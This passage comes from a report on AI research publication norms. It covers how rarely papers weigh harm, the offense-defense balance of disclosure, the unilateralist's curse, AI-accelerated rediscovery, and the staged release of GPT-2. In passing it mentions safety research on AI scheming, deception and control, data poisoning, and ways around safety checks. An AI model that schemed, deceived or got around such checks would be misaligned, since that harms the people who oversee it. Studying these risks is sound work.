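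Growth may matter more because it means that a large share of researchers are new to the field. *Position*, a 2025 critique of AI conferences, found that AI publications had grown almost exponentially over a decade, while theory and systems research grew steadily. A doctoral student told Do and colleagues that people who spend enough time in the community "get to know those norms implicitly", and that his adviser screened his proposals for problems he would have missed. Norms passed from adviser to student take years to spread, and rapid growth leaves fewer experienced people for each newcomer to learn from.

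Speed also affects authors directly. Participants in the same study described thinking about consequences as extra work that competes with the next publication. One of them, a professor of human-computer interaction, said that AI researchers can start a project and have a written paper in three months.

### What papers reward

Conference papers are short, and authors write them to persuade reviewers, so their contents are a fair guide to what the field rewards. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) examined 100 of the most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, published in 2008–09 and 2018–19. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion sentence by sentence and noted every quality presented as desirable. Performance appeared in 96 papers, generalization (working well beyond the original cases) in 89, efficiency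 in 84 and novelty in 77.

They also graded how far each paper considered its potential for harm. One paper discussed negative impacts, a second mentioned the possibility, and 98 did neither. The grades seem reliable, because two people graded 40% of the papers and their agreement on this question was 0.79, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But 68 of the papers did not mention any social need or impact, good or bad, so the omission was not limited to harms. The papers were also highly cited, so they may not be typical, and they predate 2020, when NeurIPS started to require statements about the effects of research.

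In a larger and more recent study of related questions, *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, Jiang, August and colleagues (2025) used word lists to find ten values in 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. AI fields such as computer vision emphasised performance, generalizability and novelty, while computer architecture and operating systems emphasised efficiency and performance. A preoccupation with technical merit is therefore common across computing and can't by itself explain what is different about AI.

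Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a language model to classify 69,290 papers accepted at ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, based on their titles and abstracts. Papers mainly about AI safety, which they defined narrowly as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, grew from 0.5% to 6.4% of the total. Papers mainly about ethics stayed between 5% and 7%. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. This gap is partly due to how they defined such harm, since general references to harmful content or catastrophic risk did not count. Even so, only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about controlling AI systems, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk.

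Harm has thus become a much bigger research topic since the papers that Birhane and colleagues read were published. But Silva and Oduro counted papers about harm, not authors who considered what their own results might do. A field can have many ethics specialists while everyone else leaves the subject to them. A senior language researcher told Do and colleagues that some people in machine learning decide to "focus on algorithms and not worry about social issues".

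Opinion seems to have shifted. *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers in Assessing, Articulating, and Addressing the Potential Negative Societal Impact of Their Work* (2024) describes a "sea-change" in thinking about responsible research in computing and lists several major conferences that now ask authors about negative effects. All 20 researchers in the interview study said that considering consequences was important. The near-total silence on the subject in older papers is therefore better evidence about incentives than about researchers' private beliefs. An author who spent half a page on possible misuse had half a page less for results, and reviewers had no particular reason to reward the discussion.

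### General methods

Whittlestone and Ovadya offer a more charitable explanation. Much AI research produces very general capabilities, so it is hard to tell at the start what harm they might do. The NeurIPS author checklist, whose wording *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) reproduces, allows for this by stating that many papers are expected to be foundational and not tied to particular applications. Authors should point out a harmful use if there is a "direct path" to it, such as from better generative models to deepfakes. The field also prizes generality, as the count for generalization shows, so the most highly regarded papers may be the hardest to assess for harm.

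Interviews by Do and colleagues offer some evidence on whether generality stops researchers from anticipating consequences. Nine of the 20 participants worked mainly in AI, and all had built systems as part of their research. Eighteen recalled at least one project with unintended consequences, yet none of the 20 regularly tried to anticipate consequences in their work. Ten said they spent too little time thinking about them, and four said they spent none. They considered consequences when a grant application, an IRB or a conference prompted them to, or when something had already gone wrong.

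The study participants' reasons had more to do with working conditions than with the nature of AI. The two main barriers were the lack of an established method for thinking about a technology's social effects and the pressure to publish fast. Some methods exist, such as Envisioning Cards, a deck of prompts, but nobody in the study had used them. Most such tools are meant for product designers, and they take time to use.

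Participants mentioned the generality of their work mainly as a reason not to worry. Nearly all thought their work was too preliminary to do much harm, though none could say at what stage research would need a closer look. One language researcher reasoned that anyone who wanted to generate fake news at scale probably wouldn't have used the team's model. The same researcher had once worked on a computer vision project that made it easier for the NSA to spy on people, and had not anticipated that use, even though it was "kind of why they were funding us".

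The study is small, and it recruited only people whose work had led or could lead to systems for the public, so it can't show how theorists see the issue. For a new way of training neural networks, a list of possible harms might be too long to be useful. But many AI papers are much more specific, and an experienced colleague can often spot a problem. Early in one participant's doctorate, his adviser turned down an idea because it could have negative uses.

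Biologists also responded differently to the same difficulty. Recombinant DNA was a general method, and nobody knew in 1974 what it might do, so Paul Berg and his colleagues paused.

### A divided field without a founding accident

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020), which drew on two workshops held with Partnership on AI, argued that people research, develop and fund AI in so many different ways that there had been few efforts to create publication norms, and those that existed often contradicted one another. The most obvious division is between universities and companies. An academic needs publications to get a job, while a company may have commercial reasons for secrecy, so the same rule would affect them differently.

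The two groups overlap a great deal. In Birhane and colleagues' sample, the share of papers with an author from a company rose from 24% in 2008–09 to 55% in 2018–19. If funding counts as well, 79% of the later papers had ties to a company and 81% had ties to a university, so at least 60% had both. All 20 participants in the interview study had also worked in industry or collaborated with it. These researchers attend the same conferences and write papers together, so a shared norm could spread easily among them.

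AI research has no shared authority, since no single funder has as much influence over it as the NIH has over academic biology. This is a serious obstacle to enforcing a rule, but less so to agreeing on one. The norm of openness, for example, spread across universities and companies without anyone in charge.

AI has also had no disaster that people can trace to a particular piece of research and that makes the case for a rule obvious. Do and colleagues suggest that computer scientists may deflect responsibility partly because they know few cautionary tales. But of the 18 participants who described a bad experience of their own, 13 said it had affected their later research decisions, and three had abandoned a project or an idea. One of them changed her research topic after commenters on Reddit raised a problem that had not occurred to her.

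Other researchers seldom hear about such experiences. Two participants discovered harmful effects after publication and wanted to warn readers, but they could not revise their papers without retracting them or adding substantial new work. A participant who searched similar papers for problems found that the authors often hadn't documented any. AI research may therefore lack a shared record of past problems, in addition to having had few accidents.

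Public controversies have not led to similar rules in AI research. In 2020, researchers campaigned against Springer's planned publication of a paper that claimed to predict criminality from people's faces. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute used the case to argue for more filters before publication, since reviewers usually judge only scientific merit. But a campaign against one paper does not create a procedure for handling later ones. An accident is not necessary for a field to act, since biologists paused their recombinant DNA experiments even though none had caused a disaster.

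### The norm AI does have

Defenders of current practice would say that AI research already has a good norm, openness, which developed because it works. Results hold up more often when authors share their code and data, and outsiders can find flaws that a developer missed. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, although it wants more restraint, warned that without transparency many weaknesses may go undetected, including vulnerability to data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model's training data.

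Openness also lets poorer institutions use work they could not afford to do themselves. A university without the money to train a large model can study one that another group has released. Whittlestone and Ovadya warn that restricting research could give a few wealthy groups and nations disproportionate control over AI. This is probably the most important argument for openness, because assessing the harms of a single paper would not capture this loss. But openness has not prevented concentration so far. In the sample of influential papers, ties to the largest technology companies more than tripled in a decade, to 66%. The concentration might have been worse without open publication, but access to papers does not provide the computing power needed to train large models.

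Some people have tried to write both openness and caution into the same rules. The 2018 Montréal Declaration for Responsible AI states that AI research "should remain open and accessible to all", but also that it is prudent to restrict publication when misuse is highly probable and would endanger public health or safety. In practice, conferences, hiring committees and code-sharing websites support openness, while caution has had very little support.

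The openness norm also affects what people feel responsible for. In an earlier interview study cited by Do and colleagues, contributors to open-source deepfake software felt unable to control what others did with it, because letting anyone use the code is a core principle of open source. Researchers who depart from the norm can also expect criticism, as OpenAI found when it held back the full version of GPT-2 in 2019. Anyone proposing harm checks therefore has to persuade people who already have a norm of openness and good reasons for it.

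### Computer security as a check

Computer security shares many of these conditions. Anyone with a computer can look for flaws in software and post them online. The people who do so work in universities, in companies or on their own, and no single body has authority over them. Many value openness as much as AI researchers do. Cryptographers, for example, publish their designs so that others can try to break them. The table compares the two fields.

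| Explanation | Does it apply to computer security? | What it still explains about AI |
|---|---|---|
| IRBs protect only participants | Yes | Why existing committees miss the harm |
| No gate | Yes | Why a rule would be easy to evade |
| Volume and speed | Less, because the field has grown more steadily | Why checks are hard to staff and habits slow to spread |
| No reward for considering harm | Less, because reporting a flaw earns credit | Much of the gap |
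| General methods | Less, because a flaw is usually in a particular product | Why there is often nobody to warn |
| Fragmentation | Yes | Why enforcement is hard |
| No founding accident | No | Perhaps why nobody felt any urgency |

Computer security had something like a founding accident. In November 1988 a graduate student released the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine and overloaded thousands of computers on the early internet. The US Defense Department responded by funding a centre at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate responses to such incidents, and the university later published a standard guide to coordinated disclosure. AI research has had no equivalent institution, though one case can't prove that it needs a disaster to get one.

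The incentives differ even more. Under coordinated disclosure, a security researcher still publishes with full credit after a limited wait. The finding is, in a sense, the harm assessment, because the paper exists to show that something can go wrong. Whittlestone and Ovadya note that the wait also gives people time to build defences. An AI researcher with a better voice-cloning method gets no credit for delaying it, a rival may publish first, and there is often no identifiable person who would use the extra time to fix the problem. After this comparison, incentives, the lack of anyone to warn and the strength of the openness norm remain the strongest explanations. IRB rules, the missing gate and fragmentation do not explain much on their own.

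Even security has solved only part of the problem. Coordinated disclosure covers flaws in existing products, and some security conferences have ethics rules, but neither helps researchers predict what their own inventions will do once other people have them. Do and colleagues took the title of their paper from a security researcher, who said that anticipating consequences was important but "really hard".

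## When does withholding research reduce harm?

Withholding research may not prevent a harmful use that researchers foresee. Criminals may already have the method or soon work it out, and people who could build a defence may learn more from the paper than criminals would. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) weigh these effects using the security value of disclosure, which is positive if publication reduces deliberate misuse overall and negative if it increases it. This measure excludes other benefits of publishing, such as faster science and economic growth, so a paper with a negative security value might still be worth publishing.

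### What attackers and defenders gain

Publication helps attackers only if they would not otherwise discover the knowledge themselves or learn it from one another. They must also notice the paper, understand it and have whatever else the attack requires. Shevlane and Dafoe infer that publication makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who can apply a result but could not discover it. An intelligence agency may not need the voice-cloning paper, and a petty fraudster may not understand it. A competent programmer working for a criminal gang could be in the zone.

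Who could misuse published research depends partly on what a team releases. Code and weights make misuse possible for people with less skill or money, while a new idea matters most to expert groups that had nearly found it themselves.

Like attackers, defenders benefit only from knowledge that is new to them and they can use. Their benefit also depends on how many more people will start working on a defence, whether an effective one exists, and whether it can reach everyone who needs it at a reasonable cost.

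Disclosing a software flaw after a short wait tends to favour defenders. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers may well find the flaw even if nobody discloses it, because software flaws are plentiful and easier to find than scientific discoveries.

Flaws in physical locks are hard to fix after they are published. In 2003, a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. Locksmiths called him irresponsible because the only complete remedy was to replace master-key systems building by building. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case. Publishing methods of enriching uranium in the 1960s would have made it easier for India and Pakistan to destroy each other's cities, without helping anyone protect themselves from an attack.

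### Why AI differs from software flaws

When OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, it took the term "responsible disclosure" from computer security, and critics who wanted a full release also drew their arguments from that field. Shevlane and Dafoe think the comparison makes publication look safer than it is. AI often imitates people, so its misuse tends to exploit the ways people deal with one another. In one case they cite, criminals faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone, exploiting the habit of recognising people by voice. That habit is useful, and no software update can remove it.

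The table applies their questions to a typical software flaw and to the voice-cloning method.

| Question | Software flaw | Voice-cloning method |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get it anyway? | Often | Some states might; most fraudsters would have to wait |
| Can they use it? | Easily, if someone supplies working attack code | Easily with the weights, less so with the paper alone |
| What do defenders learn? | Exactly what to repair | Some help with detection; they already know the general danger |
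| Is there a fix? | Usually a complete one | Partial ones, such as detection or calling back |
| Can the fix spread? | Quickly, through updates | Slowly, through banks, phone companies and habits |

Publishing a model can help defenders build software that recognises AI output, but attackers can train their systems to evade a detector. For example, researchers used a detector to filter out the articles it could recognise from the output of Grover, a 2019 model that writes fake news. The remaining articles were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them. A detector for cloned voices might also have to monitor ordinary calls, and would sometimes flag real people.

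Defenders may also need publication less than attackers do. When misuse happens on a large platform, the defender is a company like Facebook, which employs many AI researchers and could probably make the discovery itself. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security on balance in "a significant fraction of cases", and more often than in computer security. They reason from general features of the field and do not measure harm, so the size of that fraction is unknown. Their argument is also weaker for flaws in a particular AI product, because the company that runs the product may be able to fix them.

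They add that authors should judge the line of research a paper belongs to as well as the paper itself. Some people thought GPT-2 was harmless because its text was hard to steer towards a chosen message, but within months later models began to remove that limitation.

### What publication adds

Harm that would happen anyway is no reason to withhold a paper. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call the harm a release adds its marginal risk. They were writing about open models, whose weights anyone can download, but the same reasoning applies to papers. An analyst first describes the threat and the likely attackers, then establishes how much of the harm already occurs and what defences exist. The analyst can then estimate what the release adds, consider how easily defenders could adapt, and state the assumptions behind the estimate.

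Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of different kinds of misuse and found that six had not completed all these steps. Those six may have been right about the danger, but they did not show that open models increased it.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" (February 2024) assessed the risk that open models add to existing tools for two kinds of misuse. It found the added risk of faked sexual images considerable and defence hard. People already made such images with Photoshop, but open models let non-experts make them of a specific person, and some run on a phone. The paper rated the added risk low for software that finds security flaws, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the new ones too. That rating assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. It is now out of date because AI has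 become far better at finding and exploiting flaws.

Marginal risk and Shevlane and Dafoe's approach differ on what to treat as already available. Authors often argue that their paper adds little to earlier work, or that another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe want authors to set both arguments aside and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Otherwise, ten groups could each publish because they correctly expect the other nine to do so. Marginal risk seems the better guide for information that anyone can already download, since withholding a paper won't make it unavailable, while the whole-field question seems better for work that other researchers could still hold back.

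### What a delay is worth

Even if another group will eventually publish, a delay can help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fraudsters will steal $1 million a month from the time a voice-cloning method becomes public until banks have a defence. Banks need 12 months of full-speed work to build that defence. Another group will discover and publish the method in month 6, whatever the first team does.

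| What the team does | Defence ready | Total fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes now | Month 12 | $12 million |
| Withholds and tells nobody | Month 18 | $12 million |
| Withholds and briefs the banks, which work at half speed until month 6 | Month 15 | $9 million |
| Withholds and briefs the banks, which work at full speed | Month 12 | $6 million |

Telling no one only postpones the fraud, because the banks start work six months later. In general, if fraud costs *h* a month, rediscovery takes *L* months and defenders work at a fraction *s* of full speed until then, delaying publication saves *h* × *s* × *L*, up to the full cost of publishing now. With the banks at full speed, the delay would save $1 million if rediscovery took one month, and all $12 million if it took 12 months or more.

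Silence can even be worse than publishing. If a gang independently discovers the method in month 3 and steals $500,000 a month without anyone noticing how, total fraud rises to $13.5 million. Delay also costs legitimate users money. If the method is worth $400,000 a month to translators and audio editors, a six-month delay costs them $2.4 million. After subtracting that loss, the delay still saves $3.6 million if the banks work at full speed, but only $600,000 at half speed.

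If no defence is possible, however, fraud continues indefinitely after publication, so a six-month delay prevents $6 million of it even if nobody uses the time.

The lag also depends partly on other researchers. If a shared norm persuaded the second group to wait until month 12, the banks could finish first and prevent all the fraud. This is a practical reason to ask what the whole field should do.

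### Deciding alone

Suppose ten groups hold the same result and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each group has an independent 10% chance of misjudging this and publishing. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 65%. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It can arise even if every group is unselfish and unbiased, because the group most optimistic about publishing decides for all of them.

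In their model, each group's estimate of the value of publishing is the true value *V* plus a random error. If *F*(*x*) is the probability that the error is below *x*, a group mistakes a harmful publication for a good one with probability *p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*). With *N* groups, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is −1, each group has about a 16% chance of making this mistake. With four groups, the chance that at least one publishes is about half.

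The 65% chance that at least one of the ten groups errs assumes that their errors are independent. Groups that read the same papers will make some of the same mistakes, and if all ten always erred together, the chance would be 10%. On the other hand, real researchers also want credit, which makes each of them more likely to publish than the altruists in the model.

A group that thinks publication is worthwhile should therefore ask whether others have the same result and have withheld it. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high a group's estimate of the value of publishing should be before it publishes, assuming that true values average zero and vary as much as the errors in the estimates. A lone group should publish if its estimate is above zero. If two groups have the result, each should require an estimate of at least 0.54 standard deviations, and if four have it, at least one standard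 deviation.

Few people can do this calculation for a real paper, but there are simpler remedies. The groups could compare their evidence, although this is difficult when the evidence itself is hazardous. They could also take a majority vote or let one member decide. Even an arbitrarily chosen member would work fairly well, because only one person's error would count. Groups that can't contact one another could each publish only if they expect that most of the others would approve.

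The same arithmetic leads to too much caution when any one person can block publication. If ten people must all approve a beneficial paper and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly refusing, they will block it 65% of the time. This error is more likely where a company's lawyers, managers and security staff each have a veto, or where a committee needs consensus.

Excessive caution is also more likely where people already hesitate to defy their peers. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers and revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, would probably have kept quiet if he had deferred to an imagined vote among everyone with access. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that much progress has come from mavericks, but reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that science now rewards originality, so less holds researchers back than in the past.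 *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, argues that people tend to invoke the curse when they want to stop someone else from acting. In AI research, career incentives and the norm of openness both favour publishing, so the curse is a reasonable worry for most university groups. It is less relevant to a company that already keeps most of its work secret.

### Openness and power

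Withholding a result also leaves control of it with whoever found it. Kapoor and colleagues object that the developer of a closed model alone decides how it may behave, even when many people depend on it. If the weights are open, others can change the model's behaviour without the developer's permission. Relying on a few models is also risky because everything built on them inherits their flaws. The Meltdown and Spectre attacks similarly affected huge numbers of computers because so many used chips from Intel and ARM. But open weights do not reveal the training data or make the chip market less concentrated.

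Secrecy can also hide dangers from the public. *When it Comes to AI, What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us* (Bengio and Stix, 2025) describes the AI that companies develop privately for internal use as a serious threat to society. Shevlane and Dafoe acknowledge that openness helps outsiders see what laboratories are doing and hold them to account.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes a compromise for safety research. A committee would review each decision to withhold material, with a named outside reviewer for more important claims. Its members would sign a public log entry listing the kinds of material withheld and a date for reconsidering the decision. Outsiders would then at least know that something had been withheld, which would make it harder to pass off commercial secrecy as caution.

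The amount of power at stake depends on the result being withheld. Withholding instructions for making a pathogen deprives the public of little, but withholding a general method for training better models could give its owner a lasting advantage.

### The debate among AI safety researchers

AI safety researchers have to decide whether to share their own ideas, because an insight into how a model works may also help someone build a more powerful one. *Don’t Share Information Exfohazardous on Others’ AI-Risk Models*, an online essay, uses "exfohazard" for information that is harmless for one person to know but dangerous once widely known. Its main example is insights into AI capabilities. Researchers disagree about where the danger from AI lies and can't be sure who is right, so the essay advises them not to spread what a colleague considers hazardous. That would protect against the unilateralist's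 curse, but it nearly gives every colleague a veto, which risks too much caution.

The strictest advocates of withholding want to keep almost all ideas about AI among trusted safety researchers. They argue that far more people and money go into making AI capable than into making it safe, so a public idea will mostly be used to advance capabilities. Others doubt that safety researchers have many ideas that company researchers lack. They think a useful training trick takes deliberate work and testing, so a safety researcher is unlikely to publish one by accident. The advocates of withholding reply that even ordinary ideas help advance capabilities when they reach enough people.

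Secrecy also harms the field itself. Researchers without ties to a major laboratory can't work on threats they have never heard of, and a small group has little legitimacy to decide what everyone else may know. A newer argument for secrecy is that language models learn from public text, so a detailed description of how an AI might misbehave could teach a model to do it.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that rivals could all benefit from some research on testing for dangerous capabilities, but warns that methods for drawing more dangerous capabilities out of a system could be sensitive to share. This distinction is easier to apply than a general suspicion of new ideas, but the two kinds of research overlap, because a good test often has to draw out a capability to measure it.

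### When AI can find the result itself

Withholding works only while nobody else finds the result, and that period may be short even without AI. In 2025 Craig Gidney, a quantum computing researcher, found a way to carry out quantum attacks on a common type of encryption with a tenth of the computing resources. Someone with a future quantum computer might use such an attack to steal cryptocurrency. Google kept the method secret and in March 2026 published a zero-knowledge proof. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* explains that the company published the proof so that outsiders could check its estimates without seeing "sensitive attack details".

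*The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026) reports that a French researcher matched the method about two months later by reading the team's earlier papers. Bischoff's *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* says the secret lasted only "a few days", but Gidney's dates are first-hand. Gidney now thinks the team should have published. The proof created the attention hazard again, because announcing a secret solution attracted people to the problem and assured them that it could be solved.

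AI can further shorten the time before someone else rediscovers a withheld result. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) reports that The AI Scientist, a system that carries out research from idea to written paper, proposed nearly the same core idea as a human study, though the humans executed it better. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) compared papers by AI agents with two human-written ones and found the agents capable of all the engineering. Both of the agents' papers exceeded the NeurIPS page limit, but that would not matter to someone who wanted to use the research for fraud.

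In mathematics, AI has already overtaken people working on the same problem. On 7 September 2026, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster announced progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluids. The next day, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved it. 张 (2026) reports in *AI开始“抢跑”，科研规则面临新考验* that Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained on material he had entered into its tools, which the company denied. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, told the reporter that AI doesn't need scientists' private data to reach their results first, because public knowledge is enough. Sara Hooker, who co-founded an AI company, replied that agents are still poor at asking the right questions. If she is right, keeping a question secret may offer more protection than withholding the answer.

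AI also produces hazardous results of its own. In November 2026 Anthropic had an AI-discovered quantum attack on the mathematics behind several new encryption standards. It briefed cryptographers on 16 November and published the attack two weeks later. One of the cryptographers posted a cryptographic hash of the paper's title, much as Partnership on AI had suggested authors do to establish credit. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *Now It Can Be Told* that someone then used two AI models to guess plausible titles until one matched. Hashing the whole paper is safer because its text is much harder to guess.

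The attack needs a large quantum computer and far more computation than older methods, so nobody can use it yet. Aaronson therefore saw no reason to wait once rumours were circulating. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a group of cryptographers welcomed the advance notice and expected someone to improve the attack soon. The two weeks had at least let them prepare advice for the day of publication, such as combining encryption schemes based on different mathematics. In July, Willison (2026) had quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green as saying that there was no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was still choosing its new ones. By Shevlane and Dafoe's criteria, the case for publishing was strong because defenders could act on the result and attackers could not.

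Delay can still prevent much of the harm when AI speeds up rediscovery, if AI also speeds up defence. If AI cut the time to rediscovery in the fraud example from six months to one, a delay would prevent only $1 million of the $12 million in fraud. But if AI also cut the work on a defence from 12 months to two, a one-month delay would again prevent half the fraud. AI can speed up a software patch, but it can't make every bank change its procedures or persuade people to stop trusting familiar voices. Faster rediscovery therefore reduces the benefit of withholding most for social weaknesses, which were Shevlane and Dafoe's main reason for being more careful with AI than with software flaws.

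AI also makes the unilateralist's curse worse by increasing the number of groups that can reach a result. If 100 groups each independently have a 1% chance of wrongly deciding to publish, there is a 63% chance that at least one will.

*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) concludes, contrary to Gidney, that unconditional openness may no longer be viable for some risks, such as biological ones, because AI scientists could produce dangerous knowledge quickly and nobody could withdraw it. But restricting papers would not be enough, because people could ask an AI to work out what the papers left out.

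## What happened when AI researchers and companies held work back?

AI researchers have held back both models and findings. A company can keep a model's weights private and still publish a paper about it or let people use it online. A finding, such as a way around a safety check, is harder to release in part, because anyone who reads it learns all of it. Most of the well-documented cases concern models, including the case that made AI publication norms a subject of public debate.

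### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a short prompt with several coherent paragraphs. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses OpenAI feared, such as misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive posts and spam. OpenAI published a technical paper, a much smaller version of the model and code for generating text, but withheld the full model, the training code and the training data. It called this an experiment, said it wasn't sure the decision was right, and expected that some other groups could reproduce the model anyway. It hoped to limit who could do so at first and give the field time to discuss the model.

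OpenAI had no schedule for the full model until May, when it adopted a staged release. The table lists each model's size in parameters, which are the individual numbers in its weights.

| 2019 | Model released | What else came out |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, to help people build detectors |
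| August | 774 million | A template agreement for sharing models with partners |
| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | A detector for GPT-2's text |

OpenAI itself decided when to release each version of GPT-2, after talking to outside researchers, companies and policymakers. It released the 355-million-parameter version partly because it thought many groups could already train something similar. It also gave four research organisations access to the larger versions so that they could study the risks before the public release.

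*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reported the partners' findings. Researchers at Cornell University had GPT-2 continue a *New York Times* article, picked the most readable results and asked people whether they were credible. Readers found stories from the 355-million-parameter model credible about 66% of the time. The figure for the two larger models was about 75%, statistically similar to that for real *Times* articles. The Cornell team then repeated the test, replacing hand-picking with an automated process, which is closer to how a spammer would work. OpenAI reported credibility scores of 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the full model. Readers who noticed errors often explained them away.

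In August, OpenAI said that evidence of convincing text made it more cautious about releasing language models. In November, it said that the small gap between the two largest models made it more inclined to release the full one. These positions are compatible because GPT-2's text was good enough to worry about, but the last increase in size added little to what people could already download. The surveys covered only part of the risk because they measured whether people believed the text, not whether easily produced text would lead anyone to spread more disinformation.

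Another partner, a centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute, trained GPT-2 further on four kinds of extremist writing. The resulting models produced propaganda consistent with each ideology. This showed that misuse was possible, but not that any extremist group was attempting it.

OpenAI's own detector recognised text from the full GPT-2 model with about 95% accuracy, but OpenAI thought a working system might need 99.9% or more. If 1% of 10,000 posts came from GPT-2 and the detector was wrong about 5% of posts of either kind, it would catch 95 of the 100 fake posts but also flag 495 genuine ones. More than four in five flagged posts would then be genuine. At 99.9% accuracy, it would flag only about ten genuine posts. OpenAI therefore recommended combining detectors with human judgment and information about the accounts that post the text.

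OpenAI also monitored public forums where people had previously organised disinformation and hate campaigns. It found some discussion of misusing GPT-2, mostly by people with little technical understanding, but nobody writing the code to do it. The discussion had declined by mid-May, and OpenAI attributed the earlier interest to press coverage of its own warning about the model. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that this monitoring could miss states and sophisticated criminals, the groups they thought most able to misuse GPT-2. They also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

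### The replications

By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had publicly released a full-size version. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, had tried to replicate GPT-2 using free computing time from Google. He spent about 200 hours on the project and announced that he would release his model on 1 July unless someone persuaded him not to.

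*The hacker learns to trust*, an online post that quotes Leahy at length, describes how he changed his mind about publishing his model. Three OpenAI researchers talked to him for about an hour, which he appreciated, but did not convince him. Buck Shlegeris, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, then persuaded him with an argument that did not depend on GPT-2 being dangerous. Shlegeris argued that someone would eventually build a dangerous model, and that by then researchers would need to be used to delaying a release without fear of ridicule. Leahy still stood by most of his original case for publishing, but he kept the model private to help establish that norm.

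Leahy's restraint probably prevented very little harm. In an addendum to his announcement, he reported that his copy of GPT-2 was much worse than the original. On a standard test of predicting Wikipedia text, where lower is better, it scored 43.79 to GPT-2's 18.67. He doubted it was as dangerous as even the smallest model OpenAI had released. But he thought it might still save someone computing time in building a better model, and that releasing it would undermine his message. Because his copy was so weak, the case is weak evidence that researchers will hold back something valuable, though it is good evidence that conversation can change a researcher's mind.

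Gokaslan and Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, and their colleagues released a full-size copy of GPT-2 soon after OpenAI's August release, while OpenAI was still withholding its own (*OpenGPT-2*). The students had no previous experience of language modelling, and they estimated the computing cost at about $50,000. Their copy scored about as well as the original on most of their tests. They argued that if they could do it, so could many others, and that defenders needed large language models to detect text generated by similar ones.

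This is close to the unilateralist's curse. Several groups held back, but only one had to disagree for a full-size model to become public. The groups also had trouble contacting one another. OpenAI complained that it was unclear whom to approach in other organisations about unreleased work, and the Brown team tried several times to reach GPT-2's developers with technical questions but failed. A conversation might not have changed the Brown team's decision, but Leahy's case suggests that it was worth trying.

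OpenAI withheld its full model for nearly nine months, but the Brown release gave the public a comparable one after a little over six. In November OpenAI acknowledged that other groups had released larger models since August. It said that it had kept to its schedule to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

The delay varied widely for later models. According to *Publication decisions for large language models*, openly published equivalents of OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, took more than two years to appear. Leading companies such as Google and DeepMind had built better models by then, so withholding GPT-3 seems to have kept the technology from the public for much longer than from OpenAI's strongest rivals. The delay can be far shorter without good security. In 2022, Stability AI tried to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion online before releasing the weights, but *The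 Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked after 12 days.

### Was the caution justified?

Critics attacked OpenAI's decision from the start. Some called it a publicity stunt, and others joked that OpenAI should rename itself "ClosedAI". EFF, a digital rights group, made a more careful case. It objected that OpenAI had shown the full model to journalists before academics and had published a list of possible dangers without rigorously assessing them, so independent researchers could not check the alarming headlines that followed. EFF also called "responsible disclosure" a misleading description, partly because OpenAI had set no date for publication. It did not say that OpenAI should have released the model to everyone.

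OpenAI partly addressed this in May by setting out a path to release and giving some researchers access. But it still chose those researchers itself, and getting access took extensive negotiation.

*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) pointed out that a small version of GPT-2 was already public, so the debate should have been about what the larger scale added. Much of the argument missed this question, though OpenAI's partners eventually produced some evidence on it. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision to withhold the full model, arguing that fake text had never been so easy to produce and people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

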